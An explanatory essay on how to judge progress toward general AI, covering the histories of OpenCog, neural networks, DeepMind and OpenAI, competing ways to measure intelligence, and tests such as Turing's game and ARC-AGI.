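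Goertzel and others released part of the software as OpenCog in 2008. Five years later, it could control characters in a simulated world of blocks, somewhat like Minecraft. After ten years, parts of it had run on Sophia, a humanlike robot that appeared on television, although people had scripted much of what Sophia said. Most AI researchers paid little attention to this work. In 2017, Goertzel's new organization, SingularityNET, raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. That makes it harder to blame a lack of money for everything that happened afterward, although some of the money went toward an online marketplace for AI services.

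Around 2020, the developers began replacing OpenCog with a redesigned system, Hyperon, because the old software was hard to use and scaled poorly. They released an early version in 2024. That year, Goertzel said human-level AGI might plausibly arrive between 2027 and 2032. As of December 2026, that period has not begun, and Hyperon has not produced a general intelligence.

The redesign also renews the excuse that important parts are missing. The project looks young to a funder who counts from 2020, but work on closely related designs goes back a quarter of a century, to 2001. To get a rough idea of how much those years should matter, suppose that in 2006 someone gave the design a 10% chance of being workable and, if it was, a 50% chance of succeeding in each decade. A workable design would then have a 25% chance of going twenty years without success, so by 2026 the 10% should have fallen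 to about 2.7%. Since Goertzel's date depended on funding that he mostly didn't get, the drop should probably be smaller.

### Neural networks

Neural networks are the best argument for giving projects more time. In July 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, a simple neural network invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". At the demonstration, a computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

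Five years later, Rosenblatt's group had a purpose-built machine with 400 light sensors that could learn to recognize letters and simple shapes. It adjusted its connections whenever it made a mistake. Rosenblatt had also shown that if any setting of the connections gave the right answer to every example, this procedure would eventually find one.

Minsky and Papert's 1969 book was about cases in which no such setting exists. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. In one example, a perceptron with weights *a* and *b* and threshold *t* has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes when exactly one of them is 1.

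- To answer yes to either input alone, *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*.
- To answer no when both inputs are 0, *t* must be at least 0.
- It follows that *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*. So the perceptron also answers yes when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

More training can't make a single-layer perceptron detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, but adding a layer can. One unit detects that at least one input is on, a second detects that both are, and a third turns on if the first is active and the second isn't. Minsky and Papert knew that networks could have more layers, but their intuition was that the extension would be "sterile", and there was no well-known, practical way to train such a network at the time.

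In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, which others had discovered earlier. The method works backward from a network's error to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs were using it to read handwritten ZIP codes, and a decade later banks were using the Bell Labs group's networks to read a substantial share of American checks. Even so, many researchers in the 1990s and 2000s preferred other methods, which were easier to analyze and often worked better on the small datasets they had.

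The 2012 image-recognition contest led most AI researchers to switch to neural networks within a few years. Each program could make five guesses about what a picture showed. The network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton missed 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. Three years later, the winning network missed less than 4% of the time. The language models of the 2020s came from this work on neural networks.

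The 2012 result came 54 years after the Navy's demonstration. An observer who gave up on perceptrons in 1969 was wrong about neural networks in the long run, but correctly expected little from the next decade and could have returned in 1986 without missing much. Progress depended far less on finishing a design than on a better way to train networks, far more data, and cheap processors that manufacturers had developed for video games. No one could have predicted from a perceptron's performance in 1963 when these would arrive.

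### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence", which Hassabis has described as a twenty-year mission. After three years, the company had a program that learned to play seven Atari video games using only the screen images and the score. The program estimated how many points each joystick move would eventually earn and corrected its estimates as it played. With the same design and settings for every game, it beat earlier learning programs on six of the games and an expert human player on three. Google bought the company in early 2014.

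By early 2015 DeepMind's program had learned 49 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. It scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to do many things right before earning a point. The method was fairly general, but it had to train a separate network for each game. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European go champion 5–0. In tests against other go programs, a version running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games. Five years later, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them.

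OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, with $1 billion in pledges and no date for AGI. In 2016 they published three goals: a household robot, an agent that could use language well enough to carry out complex tasks, and a single agent that could play a wide variety of games. After five years, OpenAI had taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube and beaten the world champions at one complicated video game, *Dota 2*, but it had not built the household robot or the agent that could play many games.

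OpenAI's GPT-3 was still worse than specialized systems at many language tasks, but it set a record on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. It got 86% right without being trained specially for the test, when the previous best was 68%. Two years after GPT-3, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the company's ten-year mark its models were writing software and had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

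Altman said in a 2023 interview that many people had thought the founders were insane for talking about AGI, and that an eminent scientist at a large laboratory had contacted reporters to disparage them. Founders of successful companies tend to enjoy telling such stories, so this one should be treated with some caution, but it fits the low reputation AGI had when Goertzel was looking for contributors to his book. Other critics had technical objections. In 2017 researchers at Vicarious, a rival company, showed that one of DeepMind's later methods, after learning the game *Breakout*, played badly if someone moved the paddle slightly. They were right about this weakness, but it was a poor guide to how much researchers could do with neural networks.

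### Three rules an observer could have used

Suppose an observer had checked after five years whether each project had met its own milestones, whether its results improved steadily with more data or computing power, and whether it beat narrow systems at anything. Neural networks appear twice in the table because backpropagation was nearly a fresh start in 1986.

| Project and five-year mark | Met its own milestones | Results improved with data or computing | Beat narrow systems at anything | Broad abilities later |
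|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1987 | Mostly | Only in speed | No | No |
| Cyc, 1989 | Yes, according to Lenat | Not shown | No | No |
| OpenCog, 2013 | Hard to say, as dates depended on funding | Not shown | No | Not so far |
| Perceptrons, 1963 | No | Not shown | No | Yes, after about 50 years |
| Backpropagation, 1991 | Set none as a group | Yes, on small problems | Yes, at reading digits | Yes, after about 25 years |
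| DeepMind, 2015 | Published few | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, 2020 | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, on a few tests | Yes |

Milestones would have been a bad guide, because an observer who relied on them would have backed the Fifth Generation project and Cyc and probably rejected OpenAI. The Japanese engineers built the fast machines they had promised, and Lenat's team entered facts into Cyc as planned. These milestones measured completed work, but neither group had shown that the work would produce intelligence. OpenAI missed most of its goals because its researchers found something more promising and moved people to it. Milestones are still useful for judging whether a team can keep to a schedule.

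Judging projects by whether they improved steadily with more data or computing power sorts every row correctly except the perceptrons of 1963. AlphaGo's rating on a standard scale for go players, for example, rose from about 2,890 on one machine to 3,140 on a large network of machines. The scaling laws gave OpenAI similar evidence in 2020. The improvement must be in what a system can do, though. Cyc received more data every year, and the Fifth Generation machines became faster every few years, but neither change showed that they were getting better at understanding anything.

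Even so, an observer would need to see the same method improve at many different tasks, not just improve steadily at one. Chess programs improved steadily for decades as computers got faster, but they could still play only chess.

Judging the projects in the table by whether they beat narrow systems gives the same verdicts, but anyone who relied on that test alone would have misjudged EURISKO. It won its tournaments, helped to design computer circuits, and even carried over a preference for symmetry from circuit design to fleet design. Lenat gave EURISKO 40% of the credit for the tournament win and himself the other 60%, and he abandoned the approach soon afterward.

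The table can't settle whether tricky cognitive synergy is true, because under that hypothesis a sound but unfinished project should lose to narrow systems, and OpenCog did. If Hyperon eventually works, an observer who rejected OpenCog in 2013 will have made the same mistake as one who rejected perceptrons in 1963. But the perceptron's history gives the hypothesis little support. Once researchers could train networks with several layers, they got useful results on small problems within a few years, and better ones as the networks grew. They did not assemble mostly useless components that suddenly worked together.

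### How far these cases can be trusted

Anyone who proposes such rules now already knows how the projects turned out, so it is easy to choose rules that fit. The successes are also closely related. DeepMind and OpenAI both built on the neural networks that Hinton, LeCun and others had developed, and Sutskever, who helped win the 2012 contest, co-founded OpenAI. The four successes in the table are therefore closer to one success observed at four different times than to four separate ones, and a rule that picks them out may only separate projects that used neural networks from those that didn't.

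The projects that failed quietly are a bigger problem. Cyc and the Fifth Generation project were large and famous enough for people to write their histories, but most failures disappear from the lists. Wang removed Cog and OSCAR from his survey of AGI research because they were no longer active, while Cyc was still listed in February 2026. This is a reasonable way to keep a survey current, but a reader who used the survey to estimate how often AGI projects survive would get much too high a figure.

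Missing cases such as Vicarious could change the result. Vicarious was founded in 2010, the same year as DeepMind, and also aimed to build human-level AI. In 2013 it announced a program that could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep programs out. It later showed that the program needed far fewer training examples than competing neural networks. The company raised more than $100 million, turned to industrial robots, and in 2022 sold itself to a robotics company owned by Google's parent. At the five-year mark, it would have passed the test of beating narrow systems. If there were ten such cases, DeepMind and OpenAI would be two of the twelve projects that passed, and an observer who backed every project that beat a narrow system would have been right one time in six.

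## The case for measuring progress by combining many abilities

A funder who backs every project that beats narrow systems at one task will back some teams that have built only a good specialized system. In 2011, Russell Wallace proposed testing many tasks together to avoid this. Goertzel replied that the ranking would then depend on how much weight each task got. Researchers have combined abilities in several ways, all of which required choosing weights, whether explicitly or implicitly.

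### A formula for intelligence

The most ambitious attempt came before that exchange, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to any machine, animal or person. They took intelligence to be an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. Chess fits this description, with a reward for winning, and so does almost any other game, puzzle or job. The agent's score is:

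Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.
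- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.
- Σ means that the results for all the environments are added together.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because they thought an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, which hardly anyone would predict.

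Deep Blue gets a very low score because it is useless at everything except chess. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher. Anyone who worries that a measure will overrate specialists should want this ranking. The score can also rise in small steps, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, thought it would show gradual progress better than a pass-or-fail test such as Turing's.

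Nobody can calculate it. Finding K(μ) would require checking that no shorter program simulates the same environment, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes the difficulty to this "halting problem".

Legg and Veness therefore estimated the score by sampling. They generated random programs, used them as environments, and averaged an agent's rewards. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so sampling applies the weights automatically. They discarded the roughly 10% of programs that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action. The method resembles the test with unannounced tasks that Goertzel suggested the same year, since nobody can write a special program for an environment that doesn't exist yet.

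But most random programs are nothing like the problems people care about. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments of 100 bits or fewer (about a dozen typed characters) almost completely determine an agent's score. If the shortest program for simulating a hospital has a million bits, an agent's performance as a doctor hardly affects its score.

A program's length also depends on the programming language. A language designed for handling lists gives environments that involve lists short programs and therefore large weights, while one designed for logic gives more weight to logical puzzles. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some choice of language puts its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. In one of their examples, a single environment has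 99.9% of the weight, and the agent's first action there earns it either full reward forever or none. Agents that happen to start with the right action score above 0.999, and all others score below 0.001.

Nobody would choose those weights in good faith. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple languages would make little difference for highly intelligent machines. Legg and Veness agreed about very powerful agents but thought the choice of language was important for more limited ones. The weights therefore matter most for unfinished systems, whose progress is in dispute.

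### A roadmap without a score

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to plan a common route to human-level intelligence. Adams and colleagues reported the results in 2012. The group adopted Nils Nilsson's goal of building a general system that could learn, and then teaching it to do any of the thousands of jobs that humans do.

The roadmap's contributors did not agree on a definition of general intelligence, a starting point, or an order for developing abilities. Researchers who worked with robots or neural networks usually wanted to develop perception and movement first, while those who worked with logic preferred to start with language and reasoning. Any fixed order would have made one group look further along than the other, so the roadmap left the order open.

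Adams and colleagues offered seven scenarios rather than a score, and a developer could make most of them gradually harder. A system might learn unfamiliar video games, starting with something simpler than *Pong* and working up to three-dimensional games. It might work through a school reading curriculum, from picture books to judging whether an author is being fair. In a virtual preschool, one task is to watch Ben move a ball while Sam is out of the room, then say where Sam will think it is. Adams and colleagues placed the scenarios on a map of how children develop, and listed 14 areas of competence, including memory, planning and social interaction, from which to draw tasks.

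They also gave a rough guide to progress. A system that did well on tasks covering a quarter of these areas, in several scenarios, could claim interesting progress. Covering half would be very substantial progress, and at 90% its creators could say they were "almost there". "Almost there" seems too generous. In machine translation, the few problems left after the first year turned out to be much harder than all the others, and the final tenth of general intelligence could be similarly hard.

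Adams and colleagues recognized that a team could pass a long list of tasks by writing a separate program for each and a switch to choose between them. They answered that many of the tasks required learning, so the separate programs would still have to learn a great deal. They also wanted examiners to use an arbitrary preschool or textbook rather than one the developers had seen. The second precaution is probably more useful because it doesn't depend on guessing how a team would cheat.

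### From levels to profiles

In late 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a scale called *Levels of AGI*. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) compares it to the standard levels of automation for self-driving cars. The scale separates performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) from generality (how many tasks it does that well). To be "Competent", a general system must match the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. AlphaGo reached the Virtuoso level, but only as a narrow system. The general systems of about 2024 were only "Emerging", one level below Competent.

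The steps are too large to show partial progress. A system that reaches the required standard on 5% of tasks and one that reaches it on 45% can both be "Emerging". Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), proposed five degrees of generality instead. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to classifying every system as either narrow or general. Aguilera Briones adds that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests, which leaves DeepMind free to do both.

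Morris and Legg were also among the authors of DeepMind's next proposal. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divided intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Testing a system takes three stages:

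1. Give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be secret, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent group should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large and representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system beats.

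The result is a profile with ten entries, which the proposal doesn't add together. Legg, who co-wrote it, had proposed measuring intelligence with a single number in 2007. A system that scored above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, but falling below it on even one would probably make the system struggle in some.

This seems good for testing whether a system has reached human level, but less suited to early-stage projects. If a system's memory improves from nothing to just short of the weakest person's in the sample, it beats 0% of people throughout. The raw scores would show the improvement, so anyone following an unfinished system should ask for those too.

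The profiles in the proposal describe imaginary systems because many of the tests did not exist yet. In the announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing. These five make up half of DeepMind's list. As of March 2026, DeepMind thought they lacked adequate tests, and it offered $200,000 in prizes for new ones.

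### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues had already scored real systems in October 2025. Their scale has ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. They adapted the domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Most major intelligence tests given to individuals now follow this theory.

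| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

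The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take another three and a half years, and a successor to GPT-5 would reach 100 in early 2029. This projection is unreliable because three domains in the table did not improve at all. If they stayed where they were and the other seven reached full marks, the total would be only 77.

GPT-5's score of 57% is not a current figure, because OpenAI has released several newer models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025. The score also doesn't mean that 57% of the work is done. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it doesn't directly predict how many jobs AI will automate, because it measures basic mental abilities rather than professional skills. It leaves out physical skills altogether.

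One advantage of the score is its fixed end point, which many published averages lack. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks language models by averaging ten tests, and in the 2026 version of its index it replaced three that the best models had largely mastered. GPT-5.2 then led with 51, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Replacing easy tests keeps the ranking useful for customers, but a score of 51 doesn't mean a model is 51% of the way to a fixed goal, and an unchanged model's score can fall when the tests change.

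### Whether a strength can make up for a weakness

An average treats a point gained in mathematics as full compensation for a point lost in memory. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that a system could then look general while failing completely at something essential. He proposed replacing the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means. For *n* scores, s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub>, the generalized mean is:

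((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

The number *p* sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the combined score is the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* for each score *s*. As *p* falls further, the combined score approaches the lowest score, however high the other scores are.

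Suppose a system scores 90% in nine domains and 10% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is (9 × 90 + 10)/10, or 82%. Its geometric mean is the tenth root of 90<sup>9</sup> × 10, or 72%. Its harmonic mean is 10/(9/90 + 1/10), or 50%. If the developers have time to improve only one domain by ten points, the choice of mean affects which one they should pick.

| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|
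| Before | 82% | 72% | 50% |
| Weak domain rises from 10% to 20% | 83% | 77% | 67% |
| One strong domain rises from 90% to 100% | 83% | 73% | 50% |

The two improvements are equally good by the arithmetic mean, but by the harmonic mean the first is a large gain and the second is almost worthless. People who think general intelligence needs all its parts working together, as believers in cognitive synergy do, should prefer the geometric or harmonic mean, while those who think a system can work around its gaps should prefer the arithmetic mean.

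Henry Molaison, who could form almost no lasting memories after his operation, is a hard case for both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. If he scored zero for storing memories and normally on everything else, his arithmetic mean would be about 90% of a typical person's. That seems too high for a man who needed others to look after him for the rest of his life. His geometric mean would be zero, which is absurd for someone who could hold a conversation and solve puzzles.

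Fourati's solution was to average the results for every *p* from −1 to 1. This gave scores of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. His ordinary average for GPT-5 was 58%, one point above the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now give. He noted that 24% was much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test built from unfamiliar visual puzzles. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

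The 24% also depends on how Fourati handled GPT-5's zero. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so he replaced it with one millionth. If he had used 1% instead, GPT-5 would have scored about 36%. No memory test is precise enough to tell 1% from one millionth, so much of the gap between 24% and 36% comes from the choice of replacement value rather than GPT-5's abilities.

Fourati also imagined a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement was in memory storage, from 0% to 30%. Its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, but its score on his measure would jump from 24% to about 55%. Someone who saw only the second score might think the system had suddenly become fundamentally different. The jump resembles the apparent leaps that Schaeffer and colleagues traced to all-or-nothing scoring.

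Fourati's criticism of the ordinary average is still right. A reader who sees only "57%" can't tell that GPT-5 got full marks in two domains and zero in another. But this is a better argument for publishing all ten domain scores than for replacing one total with another, and Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as a weakness. A language model that can't store memories may still be able to write notes in a file and read them the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a system has the underlying ability, so they try to avoid tests that it can pass with such workarounds. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system can do, regardless of how it does it, and would test it together with any tools built into it. The same model with the same notes could therefore fail on memory under the first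 scheme and pass under the second. The second result is more relevant to an employer, provided the notes work.

### Whether human tests work on machines

Goertzel doubted that human IQ tests would help with machines, because abilities that are correlated in people need not be correlated in a program. Legg and Hutter had raised the same objection in 2007. A machine could be a collection of separate programs, one for each type of question, and get a respectable IQ while being almost useless at anything else.

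GPT-5 is not such a collection, but its scores don't go together as a person's do. It gets full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination not found in healthy adults. In 2023 Burnell and three colleagues analyzed how 29 language models did on 27 tasks and found that the models' abilities fell into three broad groups: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modeling. So abilities do cluster in machines, though apparently not in the ten domains that psychologists found in people.

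A theory drawn from differences between people may also miss abilities that nearly everyone has. Few tests for adults check whether the test-taker will remember the examiner after lunch, because almost everyone will. Hendrycks and colleagues partly dealt with this by including many tasks that are easy for people. But they could include only the tasks they thought of, and a machine may lack an ability so ordinary that nobody has thought to test it.

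In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality instead of intelligence. They compared language models on puzzles meant to test intelligence and found that the models that scored best were often not the ones people preferred to use or the ones that did best on practical tasks. They would measure generality directly, by testing models on a wide range of tasks and recording how success falls as the tasks get harder. Suppose two systems each solve 50 problems out of 100, but one solves the 50 easiest while the other solves 25 easy ones and 25 hard ones. Their averages are the same, but it is much easier to predict how the first will do on a new problem.

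Measuring progress this way requires ranking tasks by difficulty, but people and machines find different things hard. The Dartmouth organizers went wrong by assuming that the same things are hard for both. If examiners rank tasks by how hard people find them, a system that proves theorems but can't count the chairs in a photograph will look erratic, even if its failures are regular under some other ranking. Dhar and colleagues define difficulty by the resources a task requires. This is better in principle, but nobody knows what resources most real tasks require.

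The objection that human tests may not suit machines casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. A high score may mean only that the developers trained the system on similar questions, and even without such training, the system may not do as well on other tasks. A low score can also mislead, for example if the system misunderstands the format of the questions. But a system that still can't remember a correction from the day before, after examiners have tried several formats, will have trouble in almost any job, whatever the memory test measures in people.

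## Tests said to require general intelligence, and what happened when machines passed them

Some researchers have looked for a single challenge so demanding that only a general intelligence, or something close to one, could meet it. Such a test would avoid the argument about how to weight different abilities, but it would be little help in judging an early-stage project, which would probably fail until it was nearly finished. People have proposed tests like this since 1950, and machines have now passed several, so we can check whether passing them required general intelligence.

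### Chess and conversation

In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. Good players plan ahead, weigh risks and learn from their losses, so it was natural to assume that a machine would need to do the same. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would be generally intelligent, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion.

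Turing's imitation game is harder for a specialized program because the questioner can choose any subject. In one of Turing's examples, the questioner asks for a sonnet, then a sum, then a chess move. But questioners don't always use this freedom well. In 2014, a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute conversations. Its persona was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor English and the gaps in its knowledge. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, cite the program as evidence that a machine can pass by exploiting gullible judges.

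Language models have done much better. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had people chat with a person and a program for five minutes and then say which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it had been told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that instruction, they chose the same model only 36% of the time, so the test evidently measures acting as well as intelligence.

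Even a 36% rate would have satisfied Turing's prediction, which required a machine to fool an average questioner only 30% of the time in five minutes. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, managed 23% in the same experiment, so that standard was probably never demanding. Longer conversations with expert questioners would be a better test.

### Coffee, a degree and a job

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested a physical test in which a robot has to enter a stranger's house and make a cup of coffee. It must find the kitchen, work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker, and search the cupboards for a mug. Most adults can do this, but no programmer can prepare a robot for every kitchen. Robots have made coffee in demonstrations, but as of late 2026 nobody seems to have shown one doing it reliably in unfamiliar homes.

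Goertzel proposed sending a robot to university to earn a degree, as a test of whether it could learn many new subjects the way people do. Language models can now pass written exams in most subjects, but a model trained on the textbooks could do this without learning anything from the course. A robot would also have to do laboratory work and work with other students on group projects.

Nils Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005 as a replacement for Turing's. Machines would have to do the jobs that people are paid to do, and the share of jobs they could do acceptably would measure their progress. This measure makes the test unusually useful for systems that fall short of AGI. But people could also raise the share by building a separate machine for every job, so Nilsson wanted general systems that could learn any of them.

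No system is close to passing the full test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where the study was done. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Epoch is one small employer, but its work is mostly research and writing at a computer, which should suit language models better than nursing or plumbing.

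### Two ways to explain a pass

After a machine passes a test, people often decide that the test didn't require intelligence. This tendency is called the AI effect. Douglas Hofstadter quoted a saying he attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." AI researchers have complained about the effect for decades because they think critics keep raising the standard to avoid admitting that machines have become more intelligent.

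The critics can answer that nobody knew in 1958 that very fast search would be enough to win at chess, and that once people found out, it was reasonable to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence.

Looking at what else the successful machine can do helps to decide who is right in a particular case. Deep Blue had none of the other abilities that people expected from a chess champion, so chess was a poor test. The language models that pass Turing's test can also translate, write software and prove theorems, so someone who inferred from their conversations alone that they had many other abilities would have been right. Turing's test has therefore been a better test than chess, despite Eugene Goostman.

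Someone who explains a test's weakness before a machine passes is more believable than someone who notices it only afterward.

### ARC-AGI and the ability to learn

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, tried to design a test that a machine could not pass through preparation alone. In a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill is a bad measure of intelligence because developers can produce almost any level of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, given what the learner already knows and how much experience it gets. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent.

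His test, now called ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles made of colored squares on small grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to turn the largest shape red. The solver gets two attempts, and one wrong square makes an answer wrong. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles draw only on basic knowledge, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea that objects persist. Many puzzles are secret so that developers can't train on the answers.

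The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the test, has replaced it twice.

| Version | Released | Main change | A score above 80% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | | OpenAI's o3, December 2024 | 5 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Rules with several steps that depend on one another | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | 11 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Games without instructions | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Under 6 months |

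The first version had an unintended weakness. Most of its puzzles needed only one or two steps of reasoning, so a program could try huge numbers of possible rules until one fitted the examples. OpenAI's o3 scored well only by using about $4,500 worth of computing per puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at under $12 per puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2 made this kind of search much harder. The winning team reached 24% in a 2025 contest that limited computing power. Vahdati and colleagues report that the best entries needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice puzzles, and needing so much practice should count against them under Chollet's definition.

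*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and that the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people solved. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles is based on this. But Vahdati and colleagues note that the average individual scored only 60%. A model that scored 80% was therefore well ahead of the average person, even though it was 20 points below the 100% figure for humans.

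ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. A player has to explore, discover the goal, learn how the game works and carry out a plan. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs, so a machine that tries everything scores lower. At the launch, Semafor reported Chollet as saying that even the top models scored below 1%. Chollet also said that any rapid improvement would be real progress toward AGI. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra had an almost perfect score.

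### Why one model scored both 63% and 99.9%

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes GPT-6 Astra's two very different results to the use of two test setups. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down from one request to the next, and lost the rest of its reasoning. The other setup used OpenAI's tools to preserve that reasoning and shorten long histories.

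| Effort setting | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard setup, Astra scored much higher with more effort, but even at maximum effort it scored far lower than it did at low effort with its reasoning preserved. It could apparently learn the games but not reliably identify which discoveries it would need later. Preserving its reasoning also cut token use by about half on games it solved in both setups.

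ARC Prize argues that the standard setup allows fair comparisons between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players kept their memories throughout the game. About 500 members of the public played, and ARC Prize took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With its reasoning preserved and at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize acknowledged that it had been wrong to expect this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines.

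Other companies caught up within weeks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2, all from November 2026. For the original GPT-6, it lists the higher score rather than 62.7%.

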